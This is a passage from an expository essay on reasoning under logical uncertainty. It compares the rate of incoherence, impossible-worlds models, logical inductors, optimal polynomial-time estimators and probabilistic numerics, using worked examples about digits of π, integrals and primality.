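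Setting the escrow to the most the bookie could lose gives silly results for mathematical claims. A bookie with credence 0.1 in a false claim pays $10 for a $100 ticket that cannot pay out, and so loses the entire escrow. A bookie with credence 0.0001 pays one cent and also loses the entire escrow. Both have a rate of incoherence of 100 percent, although the second is almost right. Seidenfeld and colleagues therefore use a "neutral" escrow, equal to the size of the stake α. If X is a constant c and P(X) is the bookie's price for it, the neutral rate of incoherence is |c − P(X)|, which gives the two bookies rates of 0.1 and 0.0001.

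A person with incoherent credences still has to decide which further bets to accept. For example, someone might have credences of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3 that the first, second and third horses will win a race, although one of them must win. A ticket pays $10, $20 or $30 if the first, second or third horse wins. The payments weighted by their credences add up to $17, which Seidenfeld and colleagues call a pseudo-expectation because the credences sum to only 0.8. Their rule adjusts this figure for the missing 0.2, and any price from $20 to $22 then avoids raising the person's guaranteed rate of loss. If the credences summed to 1, the only price that avoided raising it would be the ordinary expected value.

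Seidenfeld and colleagues point out that the same approach gives even an incoherent bettor a reason to use Bayes' rule. If a bet on the third horse against the first is called off when the second wins, the usual formula for conditional probability gives a price of 0.3/(0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6. This price never raises the rate of loss either.

This lets Seidenfeld and colleagues drop the Stooge. The Statistician now remembers that the region is the inscribed square, but she still assigns a uniform distribution to 2/π and updates on the random points as before. Her starting price for 2/π is 0.5, so her rate of incoherence is about 0.137. The rate is typically about 0.05 after a hundred points and about 0.005 after ten thousand. They also state a general theorem for independent data and a finite number of unknown parameters. If the prior density is positive everywhere and the likelihoods are coherent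 and differ for different parameter values, the posterior almost surely concentrates on the true values and the neutral rate goes to zero.

This approach is attractive because it keeps the arithmetic of numerical methods without pretending that the reasoner has forgotten the formula. But for a constant, |c − P(X)| is the error of the estimate, so the theorem amounts to a proof that the estimate converges. A lucky guess of the right digit has a rate of zero, and a reasoner cannot calculate its own rate without knowing c, the answer it was looking for.

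The measure can even favor the wrong credences. One in ten claims of the form "this digit is a 7" is true. A reasoner who gives each claim credence 0.1 is calibrated and has an average neutral rate of 0.18, while one who gives each claim credence 0 has an average of only 0.10. Absolute error is not a proper scoring rule, so a reasoner who tried to minimize it claim by claim would replace the sensible credence of 0.1 with 0.

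The neutral rate for an integral also does not depend on the width of the error bar. In the trapezoid example, all four scalings of the prior have the same neutral rate, despite their very different error bars. The theorem does not cover that example, because points on a fixed grid are not independent random draws and a function has infinitely many unknown values.

The choice of constant also matters, and Savage's bettor was asking about a digit. After ten billion random points, the Statistician's estimate of 2/π is typically within five millionths of the truth. The corresponding error in π is about 24 millionths, far too large to give any information about the sixth decimal. Her credence that the digit is a 2 is still about 0.1, and her rate of incoherence for that claim is still about 0.9. The same data have almost eliminated her incoherence about 2/π but left her incoherence about the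 digit unchanged.

### Mistaking uncertainty for randomness

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) raise a related objection to theories of bounded reasoners. They call it a fallacy to treat the outputs of deterministic computations as random events, and say that most earlier models assume reasoners who confuse uncertainty with randomness. They credit logical inductors, which Critch helped invent, with avoiding this. They quote Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who acknowledged in 1991 that their theory treated computations as stochastic experiments "even when their outcomes are completely deterministic". Critch and Krueger complain that later work, such as that of Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass, still models unfinished computations with probabilities.

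In a real case of the fallacy, someone would use a deterministic program to test whether a number is prime, starting at even odds and believing the program is right two times in three. The program answers "prime", and their credence that the number is prime rises to 2/3. If they treated the output as a random event, they could run the program again, get "prime" again, and raise their credence to 4/5. But the second run was bound to repeat the first, so it adds no evidence.

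The model in Halpern and Pass's *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011) does not allow this mistake. In their main example, a decision maker can say whether a number is prime, gaining $1,000 if right and losing $1,000 if wrong, or pass and collect $1. Leaving aside the cost of computing, answering is worthwhile whenever the decision maker's credence in the answer exceeds 0.5005. The decision maker chooses a program to run, and both its output and its running time depend on an unknown "state". The model assigns probabilities to these states. Within a state, a deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, so running it twice changes nothing. Halpern and Pass could fairly reply that their probabilities describe the decision maker's beliefs about a fixed fact, and that nothing in the model is random in the sense Critch and Krueger object to.

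Their states also offer an answer to Seidenfeld and colleagues. Some of them are what philosophers call "impossible" possible worlds, in which a composite number is prime or a program stops sooner than it does. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, accept that such states contradict the laws of mathematics and argue that a model of mistaken beliefs needs them. If the sixth decimal of π is 7 in some states, the digit is no longer constant across states, and a credence of 0.1 in each possible value is coherent without any change of name. The bettor still loses to a gambler who knows π, since the impossible states never occur.

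The part of the objection that still holds has little to do with randomness. Critch and Krueger also argue that we cannot expect a bounded reasoner's estimates to obey the laws of probability, because obeying them takes computation, for instance to discover that two statements are equivalent. Halpern and Pass's decision maker picks the program with the highest expected utility, which requires summing over all the states for every available program. The model counts the computation needed to run the chosen program but not the computation needed to choose it, much as the Gaussian process formulas leave out the work of the matrix calculation.

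Impossible states also constrain probabilities very little. A prior over curves connects a function's values at different points, but Halpern and Pass leave the corresponding connections between mathematical claims to whoever chooses the distribution. Their framework by itself does not rule out giving high probability to a state in which a thousand-digit number is prime and a correct factoring program reports that it is divisible by 7.

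## The view that a theory must cover every mathematical statement

Someone who knows how a factoring program works should not be confident both that a number is prime and that the program will report 7 as a factor. To enforce rules like this, a theory needs credences for both claims and for any other claim that might bear on them. Researchers at MIRI therefore set out to assign credences to every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. That language can express claims about any computer program, including one that computes integrals, so the theory would cover Hennig and colleagues' problems.

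### Inductive coherence

Numerical work was one of the motives. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) opens by citing Hennig and colleagues' call for numerical methods that quantify the uncertainty in their calculations. Fully coherent credences can't express that uncertainty, because they describe what a reasoner would believe after thinking forever.

Abram Demski proposed algorithms whose credences change over time and become coherent in the limit. Coherence in the limit is too weak a requirement, because such an algorithm could hold any credence about a program's output until it had run the program, and then switch to the correct answer.

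Inductive coherence adds a condition about timing. Suppose a program can write out three lists of sentences quickly, reaching the *n*th sentence of each in time polynomial in *n* (at most a constant times a fixed power of *n*). If the axioms prove, for every *n*, that exactly one of the three *n*th sentences is true, then the sum of the algorithm's credences in those sentences at stage *n* must approach 1 as *n* grows, even if the proofs are far too long for it to have found. Its credence in a contradiction must also approach 0, and its credences must converge along any quickly written list in which each sentence provably implies the next. Credences therefore approach 1 along any quickly written list of theorems, since the other two lists can be filled with contradictions.

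*Inductive Coherence* also gives an algorithm that meets these conditions. It runs random programs, reads their outputs as mathematical claims, and accepts the claims that it can't yet show to be inconsistent with those already accepted. A claim's credence is the probability that the algorithm accepts it. But this algorithm isn't guaranteed to give credence 0.1 to the claim that the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is a 7. Logical induction, published later the same year, meets the conditions and also makes such statistical guesses.

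### A market in mathematical claims

Garrabrant and colleagues treat credences as prices. Each day the reasoner posts a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence, and a share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover adds theorems to a list. On day *n* the list might contain everything Peano arithmetic can prove in at most *n* characters.

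A trader is a program that places orders against these prices. It must write its order for day *n* in time polynomial in *n*, and the order is a formula that can depend on all prices up to and including that day's. For example, a trader might buy the cheaper of A and not-not-A and sell the other, in amounts equal to the difference in price. It can profit from the discrepancy without using the meaning of A.

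The formulas must be continuous, so a tiny change in price can't cause a jump in the order. Continuity is needed because of sentences like "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". If traders could buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at any price from 50 cents up, no price would balance their orders. With continuous orders, there is always a price in between at which they stop trading. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's prices for such sentences approach 50 cents.

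Each way of labeling sentences true or false gives a value for a trader's cash and shares. A labeling is allowed on a given day if it fits the theorems published by that day and the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not". The trader exploits the market if the values, taken over all days and all labelings allowed on each day, have a lower bound but no upper bound.

A trader can profit even if the prover never settles the sentences the trader bought. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once the prover publishes "A or B", the shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining labeling, so the trader is at least $5 ahead.

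A market is a logical inductor if it satisfies the logical induction criterion, meaning that no polynomial-time trader exploits it. This criterion is weaker than de Finetti's test, which a bookie fails by accepting even one sure loss. It allows even a thousand losses and forbids only mistakes from which an efficient program could profit without limit at limited risk.

### The price of a remote digit

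The simplest claim, "the *n*th digit of π is a 7", is too easy to settle. A program can compute the *n*th digit in time polynomial in *n*, so a trader could compute each day's answer, and the prices would approach 0 or 1. Garrabrant and colleagues instead use digits at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. Position 2ⁿ is enough for an illustration, because the time known methods take grows with the position itself.

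Suppose the market always prices the day's claim at 0.15. A trader who sells one share collects 15 cents and owes $1 if the digit is a 7. If one digit in ten is a 7, the trader gains 5 cents per share on average, or about $50 after 1,000 settled digits.

But a trader who sold a share every day would take on unlimited risk. With 500 digits unsettled, the trader would have lost $425 in an open labeling where all of them are 7s. The trader in Garrabrant and colleagues' proof therefore never holds more than one unsettled share. Its worst possible loss stays bounded while its profit grows without limit, so a market that stayed at 0.15 could not be a logical inductor. A trader who bought shares would exploit a price of 0.05 in the same way, so the price has to approach 0.10.

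Waiting makes this trader very slow. If the prover takes 2ⁿ days to settle the claim for day *n*, the trader sells on days 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and its sixth sale comes on a day whose number has 19,729 digits. Garrabrant and colleagues say they chose similar traders to make the proofs easy, and that a clever trader could profit sooner. Every trader still has to respect the limit on risk.

### How the algorithm sets prices

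Garrabrant and colleagues construct a computable market and prove that it meets the criterion. Their algorithm lists all polynomial-time traders and makes copies of each with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, scaling down any order that could take a copy over its budget. It then pools the copies into one fund, where the copy of trader *k* with budget *b* has weight 2^(−k−b).

The algorithm next searches for prices at which the fund as a whole cannot profit. Suppose only two traders trade on some sentence. An optimistic trader with weight 1/2 orders 0.9 − p shares at price p, and a pessimistic trader with weight 1/4 orders 0.3 − p, where a negative order is a sale. The fund's order is 0.525 − 0.75p, which is zero at p = 0.7. At that price the optimist in effect buys a tenth of a share from the pessimist, and the market takes no risk. The price is an average of the two opinions, weighted by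 how much each trader can bet.

With many sentences, the fund's order for one can depend on the prices of all the others, so the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that any continuous map from a cube to itself leaves some point unchanged. The map used here raises each price by the number of shares the fund wants to buy, or lowers it by the number the fund wants to sell, keeping every price between 0 and 1. At prices this map leaves unchanged, the fund buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't profit whichever sentences are true. The algorithm approximates these prices by trying one set of fractions after another until the fund can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day *n*, which keeps its total gain over all time below $1.

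If any trader could exploit these prices, one of its budgeted copies could too, and the fund would receive a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited profit. The other copies together can lose the fund at most $2. The fund's profit would then be unlimited, which contradicts the bound of $1.

### What the theorems guarantee

The most important theorems concern sequences of claims, one for each day. A sequence is efficient if a program can write out the *n*th claim in time polynomial in *n*, and a claim is decidable if the axioms prove or refute it. Weights between 0 and 1 with an infinite sum pick out part of a sequence. An efficient program must supply these weights as continuous formulas in the prices so far, the same restriction that applies to traders' orders.

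The calibration theorem covers any efficient sequence of decidable claims. It concerns the days on which the price of the day's claim lies between two fixed rational numbers *a* and *b*, with prices near the edges counted fractionally. When the total count is infinite, the fraction of true claims among those selected either converges to a number from *a* to *b* or, if it doesn't converge, keeps returning arbitrarily close to some number in that range.

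Garrabrant and colleagues show why the second case is needed, using a sequence of claims that each state that some remote digit of π is even. The first claim appears once, the next ten times, the next a hundred times, and so on. A credence of 0.5 is sensible throughout. But the tenth claim appears a billion times in a row, and if it is true, at least 90 percent of all claims up to that point are true, counting repeats. The reasoner's record then looks terrible, although its credences were reasonable.

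A forecaster can also easily fake calibration by giving 0.8 to some certain truths to offset bad forecasts of 0.8 elsewhere. A stronger theorem rules out predictable bias when feedback arrives in time. It again requires an efficient sequence of decidable claims, and the weights can be nonzero only on days f(1), f(2), f(3), ... of an increasing schedule. Here f(n) > n, and a program can compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n). A program must also be able to settle the claim for day f(n) in time at most proportional to f(n+1), roughly by the next scheduled day. The weighted average of price minus truth value (1 for true, 0 for false) then converges to 0.

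The theorem behind the π example concerns pseudorandom sequences. An efficient sequence of decidable claims is pseudorandom with frequency *p* if the weighted fraction of true claims converges to *p* for every permitted choice of weights. The price of the *n*th claim on day *n* then converges to *p*. Applying this to π requires that no efficient way of choosing digits finds 7s more or less often than one time in ten, which Garrabrant and colleagues assume but do not prove. A more general version lets *p* change from day to day and tests only weights whose total between day *n* and day f(n) stays below a fixed bound, for some schedule f. Under a similar assumption about π, this version implies that the price of the repeated claims approaches 0.5.

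Estimating an integral requires expected values of real numbers. For this part of the theory, the axioms must be able to represent every computable function. X can be any formula that can be proved from the axioms to define exactly one number between 0 and 1. Its expected value on day *n* is the average price of the *n* claims "X > 0", "X > 1/n", and so on up to "X > (n−1)/n". This value converges as *n* grows, for every such X.

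Expected values are also linear in the limit. Suppose Xₙ, Yₙ and Zₙ are efficient sequences of such quantities, and the axioms prove that Zₙ = aₙXₙ + bₙYₙ, where the coefficients are bounded rational numbers that an efficient program supplies as continuous formulas in the prices. Then the difference between the expected value of Zₙ on day *n* and the same combination of the expected values of Xₙ and Yₙ converges to 0. The feedback theorem also holds for expected values. If the axioms fix each quantity, the weights follow a schedule of the same kind, and a program can compute each scheduled value in time, then the weighted average of expected value minus true value converges to 0.

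### One integral in both theories

The integral of exp(−sin²(3x) − x²) from −3 to 3 is about 1.1433. With twenty evenly spaced evaluations, the trapezoid rule gives 1.141, and a Wiener prior scaled by maximum likelihood gives a standard deviation of 0.07. Anyone who accepts this prior can therefore be 95 percent confident that the integral is between 1.00 and 1.28. The error bar is about thirty times too wide, but the whole calculation takes a computer almost no time.

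For a logical inductor, we can halve the integral so that it lies between 0 and 1. The expected value of this half on day 100 is the average price of a hundred claims, such as "half the integral exceeds 0.57". If the prover had settled all the claims by then and the prices matched its results, 58 claims would be priced at 1 and the rest at 0. The average would be 0.58, which gives 1.16 for the integral. Later days would use more closely spaced thresholds. But if the prover has not settled the claims by day 100, no theorem restricts their prices on that day.

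The theory does have one clear advantage in that the reasoner never has to forget the formula. The Gaussian process prior left out the bounds that the formula puts on this integral. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if each integral in an efficient sequence, suitably scaled, is provably at least some number *b*, then any shortfall of the day's expected value below *b* shrinks to zero, however long the proofs are. So I. J. Good's Stooge does not need to hide the formula from the Statistician. The limit on traders' computing time, rather than a deliberate choice to ignore facts, determines which consequences of the formula have to show up in the prices.

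| | Probabilistic numerics | Logical inductors |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One numerical problem at a time | Every sentence of a formal language |
| Source of the prior | A person or program chooses it, often a Gaussian process | No explicit prior, but the order of the traders sets their starting weights |
| What counts as evidence | Computed values | Published theorems |
| Type of guarantee | A posterior after any number of evaluations, calibrated in some methods if the problem is a draw from the prior | No efficient trader exploits the prices, and most results hold only in the limit |
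| Running cost | Often close to the classical method, though matrix work can grow as the cube of the number of evaluations | A brute-force search for prices every day, far too slow for practical use |
| Chooses what to compute | Often | No |

Garrabrant and colleagues say their approach is similar in spirit to probabilistic numerics, which gives probabilistic answers to individual numerical questions, but theirs covers all queries in a language. They concede that, unlike probabilistic integration, it is not an immediate practical tool. They prefer to compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, an ideal method that no computer can run. Even so, that theory's basic idea of weighting many predictors by their record is common in practical statistics.

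### Turning a numerical method into a trader

If logical induction covers numerical problems, its prices should eventually be at least as good as the output of any efficient numerical method. We can test this by turning the method into a trader. Suppose the reasoner faces a new integral each day, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and rounded to a fixed number of decimals. The numerical method estimates the integral as *m*, the market's expected value is *e*, and the true value is *x*. The trader buys *m* − *e* units of the integral at price *e* by buying equal small amounts of the threshold claims.

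Its profit is (m − e)(x − e). Some algebra shows that this equals

½[(e − x)² − (m − x)² + (m − e)²].

If the market price is 0.50, the method's estimate is 0.60 and the true value is 0.58, the trader buys 0.10 units and gains 0.008. In general, the trader gains at least half the amount by which the market's squared error exceeds the method's. A market that stayed less accurate than the method on average would therefore lose money to this trader forever.

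The feedback theorem makes the argument precise if the integrals are spaced far enough apart to work out each answer and score each bet before the next one arrives. The trader's average profit then converges to 0. By the formula, the market's average squared error is therefore at most the method's in the limit, and it is smaller if the two keep disagreeing by a substantial amount on average.

The same trade works for error bars. For a claim such as "the integral exceeds 0.6", let *m* be the method's posterior credence in the claim and *e* the claim's price. The squared-error score is a proper scoring rule, so it compares the credences as well as the estimates. A logical inductor would eventually match the numerical method on every efficient sequence of such claims that gets timely feedback.

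That result is impressive for a theory that contains no numerical analysis, but it doesn't show that the numerical method's credences were good. If a solver's error bars are much too wide, the market only has to match or beat them. The result also applies to averages over infinitely many integrals, so it gives no reason to prefer the market's price for any single integral.

### No date by which the prices are good

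No program can compute, for every sentence and margin, a day after which a logical inductor's price for the sentence will stay within that margin of 1 if the axioms prove the sentence. If such a program existed, one could use it to decide whether any given sentence is provable, by searching for a proof while also checking, for smaller and smaller margins, whether the price is too low on any day after the computed one. One of the two searches would succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence converges to something below 1. But no program can decide provability for axioms as strong as Peano arithmetic. This limit applies to every logical inductor, including any faster one that someone might invent.

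The criterion also permits any behavior over a finite period. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on finitely many days. They give the example of setting every price to 0 on day 23, and the same could be done on each of the first million days. Even if no prices are changed, early prices might be 0.12 for "A and B" and 0.01 for B, so that the usual formula would put the probability of A given B at 1,200 percent. Savage's bettor could therefore follow a logical inductor and still make absurd bets.

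The fund's weights cause a more specific delay. Trader number 1,000 starts with about one part in 10³⁰¹ of the total, and a program containing a decent numerical solver would probably come much later in the list. It would have to build up its wealth through a great many successful bets before it had much influence on prices.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) lists the main drawbacks of the logical induction algorithm: it uses its resources inefficiently, does not decide what to think about, and has poor bounds on how fast it converges. The paper adds that the way the algorithm updates credences is not very transparent. Numerical methods do well on these points. A Gaussian process has an explicit formula for its posterior. Its user can direct all the computation at one integral and stop when the error bar is small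 enough, whereas nobody can tell the logical induction algorithm to concentrate on Goldbach's conjecture, for example.

A defender can say that the criterion is meant as a standard for good reasoning about mathematics, not a method for doing it, much as de Finetti's test is a standard for reasoners with unlimited computing power. This single condition also implies a long list of properties that people had previously demanded one by one. The defense is fair, but it limits what the theory can contribute to numerical work. Any finite record can satisfy the standard, so an engineer cannot use it to tell a good error bar from a bad one.

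### Variants and later work

The framework does not require polynomial-time traders. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest replacing them with linear-time ones, which would give a weaker inductor by the same method. The market could also include claims about the pixels of a webcam image, and so combine empirical with mathematical prediction. For practical use, they propose taking a narrow domain and a small collection of fast traders, and finding approximate prices with standard optimization methods. They leave open whether this would work.

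At least one person has written the full algorithm as a program. The package *Logical induction in Python* accompanies a guide for software engineers and is designed more for simplicity than efficiency. Its toy examples use sentences such as "the sky is blue", which help explain the algorithm but don't test whether it could compete with a numerical method.

Recent theoretical work still takes more than one approach to the problem. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents logical induction as one answer to a question that plain proof search leaves open, because proof search only reports whether it found a proof within its budget. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) constructs a coherent probability function over arithmetic as a limit of computable guesses, but this function gives every sentence probability 0 or 1. A logical inductor's limiting prices instead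 stay strictly between 0 and 1 for any sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute.

Research on heuristic estimators takes a different approach, closer to how people estimate an unfamiliar quantity. It starts from a proposal by Paul Christiano and colleagues to presume that two quantities are independent until someone gives an argument that they are related. If two long calculations each have a one in ten chance of ending in a 7, the estimated probability that both do is 1/100, and an argument connecting them would change it. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) calls this reasoning deductive because the estimate follows from arguments about the quantity itself, and calls logical induction inductive because a logical inductor gives more weight to algorithms that have done well so far.

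## The view that credences belong to methods judged over classes of problems

Someone who sees the license plate 7614829 can estimate the probability that the number is prime without factoring it. *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy and Appel, 2016) goes through the arithmetic. About 6 percent of numbers around that size are prime. This one is odd and isn't divisible by 3 or 5, and ruling out the numbers that fail those checks multiplies the proportion by 2 × 3/2 × 5/4, to about 22 percent. If a friend offers ten-to-one odds against its being prime, betting that it is prime looks very good, but the bet loses because the number is 271 × 28,099.

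Most people would say the bettor still reasoned well, because the same method gives roughly the right proportion over many such plates. Kosoy and Appel develop the view that a credence about mathematics can be judged only in this way, and that the only correct credence for 7614829 taken alone is 0.

### Why a single question is not enough

MacFie (2017) argues for this view in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*. MacFie treats a credence as the odds at which someone would bet, and defines a plausibility function as one that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every question in a class, such as all questions of the form "is *n* prime?". Some algorithm must be able to settle every question in the class, because a bet on a claim that the axioms neither prove nor refute might never pay out.

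Suppose the class contains only one question. One program always prints 1 and another always prints 0, without looking at the question, and one of them is exactly right. No other method can be more accurate, and hardly any can be faster. The reasoner doesn't know which of the two to run, but a rating based on accuracy and running time doesn't account for that. Savage's bettor, with a credence of 0.1 in a 7, therefore rates worse than a blind guesser who happens to be right. When the class is very large, a short program can't contain all the answers, so it has to use features of each question, and its average penalty measures how well it does so.

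MacFie therefore draws the questions from a probability distribution and compares plausibility functions by their expected penalty under a proper scoring rule. The best function has the lowest expected penalty among those that run within a fixed time limit. The limit affects credences much as evidence does in the ordinary theory. With another minute, the bettor could check that 7 doesn't divide the number on the plate, which would raise the estimate by a sixth.

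### An example with 100 formulas

A logical formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to its variables makes it true. Suppose that 70 of 100 formulas are satisfiable, and that a method gives each formula credence 0.7. Under the squared-error (Brier) score, the method's penalty is 0.09 for each satisfiable formula and 0.49 for each of the other 30. The average penalty is 0.21, and no other constant credence gives a lower one.

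Now suppose that a feature that is quick to compute, such as the formula's length, splits the formulas into two groups of 50, with 45 satisfiable in one group and 25 in the other. Credences of 0.9 and 0.5 have average penalties of 0.09 and 0.25 in the two groups, or 0.17 overall. An exact solver has a penalty of 0 but may need hours for a hard formula. With a limit of one second per formula, using this feature could well be the best option.

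| Method | Average penalty | Largest penalty on any formula |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 or 0.5, depending on the feature | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| Exact solver | 0 | 0 |

Judging methods by their largest penalty would reverse the order of the three inexact ones. The quickly computed feature does worst because it leads to a credence of 0.9 in five formulas that are not satisfiable. MacFie points out that always answering 0.5 is optimal in this worst-case sense for any problem that one can't solve exactly. If a method's penalty is below 0.25 on every question, its credence must be above 0.5 whenever the answer is yes and below 0.5 whenever it is no, so rounding its credences to 0 or 1 solves the problem exactly. If no method can do that within the time limit, none can beat a constant 0.5, which always has a penalty of 0.25.

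Averaging over a distribution assumes that whoever supplies the questions isn't trying to exploit the method, which matters for satisfiability. MacFie cites a result of Dan Gutfreund, Ronen Shaltiel and Amnon Ta-Shma that if a polynomial-time algorithm sets prices for satisfiability claims, some polynomial-time buyer can gain more than a fixed amount from those prices infinitely often, unless a polynomial-time algorithm can decide satisfiability exactly. Logical inductors withstand polynomial-time traders, but the known algorithm takes far longer to set its prices than any of those traders takes to place an order.

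The example also has a loophole, because a program that stores the 100 answers scores 0 and runs faster than any solver. A program can contain the answers to any finite class of questions, just as it could contain the answer to a single question, though it has to be longer.

### Optimal polynomial-time estimators

Kosoy and Appel avoid the loophole by using infinite classes. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced their approach as a framework for reasoning under logical uncertainty, in the same year as logical induction. For each size *k*, a distribution supplies questions *x*, and f(x) is 1 if the answer to *x* is yes and 0 if it is no. An algorithm P that runs in time polynomial in *k* is an optimal polynomial-time estimator if, for every other such algorithm Q,

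E[(P(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − f(x))²] + ε(k).

Here ε(k) is an allowance that must become small as *k* grows, at a rate fixed in advance. Storing the answers for finitely many sizes gives Q no advantage, because only the behavior for large *k* counts.

The setting comes from average-case complexity theory, which studies how hard a problem is on typical questions from a distribution rather than on the hardest questions of each size. In this theory, a method normally succeeds only if it answers most questions exactly. Kosoy and Appel instead count a method as successful if no other efficient method predicts the answers noticeably better.

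They introduce the idea with a small model that also applies to the 100 formulas. If a reasoner can see only one feature of a question, the credence with the lowest expected penalty is the proportion of yes answers among questions with that feature. An optimal estimator extends this from one feature to everything a polynomial-time algorithm can work out about the question.

Cryptography provides a case where the best credence is 1/2. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Suppose a one-to-one one-way function is applied to a random string of bits, and some positions in the string are selected at random. The question is whether the selected bits include an odd number of 1s, given the function's output and the selected positions. Because the function is one-to-one, this information determines the answer. But if the function is one-way, no polynomial-time method does noticeably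 better than saying 1/2 every time. Kosoy and Appel derive this from a theorem of Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin. The result is a much firmer basis for a credence of 1/2 than anyone has for the parity of a remote digit of π.

The license plate example does not fit Kosoy and Appel's theory. Polynomial-time algorithms can decide whether a number is prime, so an optimal estimator would have to be almost certain of the right answer for nearly all large numbers. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest a stricter limit on computation. Polynomial time allows far more computation than a person standing in the street can do.

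### Laws of probability for estimators

These credences don't obey the laws of probability question by question, but Kosoy and Appel prove that approximate versions hold over the whole class. One concerns calibration. Under certain technical conditions, among the questions to which the estimator gives a credence between *a* and *b*, the proportion of yes answers lies between a − √(ε/α) and b + √(ε/α), where α is those questions' share of the total probability and ε is again a small allowance. If ε is 0.0001, the margin is 0.014 when α is one half and 0.1 when α is one hundredth. When α is one millionth, the margin is 10, which puts no constraint on the proportion.

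Optimal estimators can also be combined. If two sets of questions don't overlap, adding optimal estimators for the two sets gives one for their union. Dividing an estimator for "A and B" by an estimator for B gives one for A among the questions where B holds, provided B is not too rare. Multiplying estimators works when the questions are independent in the sense that knowing one answer doesn't help an efficient algorithm with the other. Kosoy and Appel prove these rules for a slightly stronger kind of estimator, where an efficient adversary who sees the output still can't predict whether it is too high or too low.

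The rule for conditional credences is relevant to the puzzle of the $1 billion bet, in which a false claim about a digit implied anything. Kosoy and Appel show that if efficient algorithms can't rule out B, any two optimal estimators for A given B nearly agree on average, even when averaged over questions that include ones where B is false. Credences conditional on a falsehood can therefore be well defined if the falsehood is hard to detect.

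### When an optimal estimator exists

One of the existence theorems covers every problem of this kind, but its algorithm relies on "advice", a string that depends on the size of the question and the time limit but not on the question itself. The advice is the best program of a certain length. Kosoy and Appel call this construction rather trivial, and a bounded reasoner would still have to find the advice, which may be uncomputable.

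A more useful theorem applies when an efficient program can generate random questions together with their answers. For example, it can multiply two large primes and generate a question about a digit of the smaller one. The estimator generates a set of such examples, tries every short program on them, and answers the real question with whichever program had the smallest squared error. The estimator needs no advice if the generator needs none.

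The search is still far too slow to be practical. With a million steps allowed per run, the construction tries about a million programs, each on 722 examples. That takes up to 760 trillion steps, or almost nine days at a billion steps per second. None of these programs is longer than 19 bits, and hardly any interesting program is that short. The guarantee is also weak, because the allowance ε may shrink as slowly as one over the logarithm of the time limit. At a million steps this is about 0.05 times a constant factor, while the easily computed feature improved on the constant 0.7 by only 0.04.

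Without advice, some problems have no optimal estimator. Suppose all questions of a given size have the same answer, and the answers for different sizes are hard to compute. At each size, either the program that always outputs 0 or the program that always outputs 1 is exactly right. An optimal estimator has to do nearly as well as each of them at every size, so it would have to be almost perfect, which is impossible if the answers are hard enough to compute. Although the class is infinite, it contains in effect only one question of each size, so the argument about single questions applies again.

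Kosoy and Appel's theory leaves out many claims that logical inductors cover. They doubt that "there are no odd perfect numbers" has a meaningful probability, because nobody can say how long it would take to settle a bet on it.

### The prior as a distribution of problems

Numerical analysts have long judged their methods in a similar way. Oates and Sullivan explain that average-case analysis rates a numerical method by its average error under a probability distribution over problems. They point out that a comparison must allow each method the same amount of computation, because almost any sensible method becomes exact with unlimited computation. Joseph Kadane and Grzegorz Wasilkowski showed in 1985 that the methods with the smallest average error are the ones a Bayesian would choose using the distribution over problems as a prior.

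On this approach, a Gaussian process prior describes a population of integrands, as it did for Sul'din. This largely avoids Seidenfeld and colleagues' objection, because the reasoner can use a method that ignores the integrand's formula without pretending not to know it. Such a method may still be less accurate than another that uses the same amount of computation.

However, someone has to choose the population. The trapezoid rule's error bar for the integral of x² was far too wide because x² is nothing like a typical Brownian path. If we treat x² as one of the quadratic functions instead, the natural choice is Simpson's rule, which fits parabolas and so integrates every quadratic exactly, and the right error bar is zero.

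### Knowing how to answer

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that complexity theory also helps explain why people are not logically omniscient. He discusses the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's example of people who can confirm that 43 × 37 = 1,591, for instance by working out 40² − 3², but get stuck when asked for the prime factors of 1,591. The two answers contain the same information, so it is hard to say whether these people know it. Aaronson suggests that knowing an answer often means having an algorithm that answers a family of questions in a reasonable time. People have a fast method for multiplying but not for factoring, so they can know one answer without knowing the other.

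On this account, a reasoner can know everything that follows from its abilities without being omniscient. In 1965 Alan Cobham listed a few basic functions, such as addition and multiplication, and rules for combining them that generate exactly the functions a computer can evaluate in polynomial time. Someone who could compute all of these functions still couldn't play perfect chess on boards of every size, because that takes exponential time.

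Perfect play on the ordinary chessboard, however, takes a fixed number of steps, perhaps 10⁶⁰, and any fixed number counts as polynomial. Aaronson replies that results about large sizes are usually informative about practical ones too, but he claims only that complexity theory solves the problem of omniscience in the limit of ever larger questions.

### One question in many classes

Aaronson also notes that one question can belong to several families of problems. "Is 432,150 composite?" is an instance of deciding whether a large number is composite, which people find hard, and also of the very easy problem of deciding this for large numbers that end in 0.

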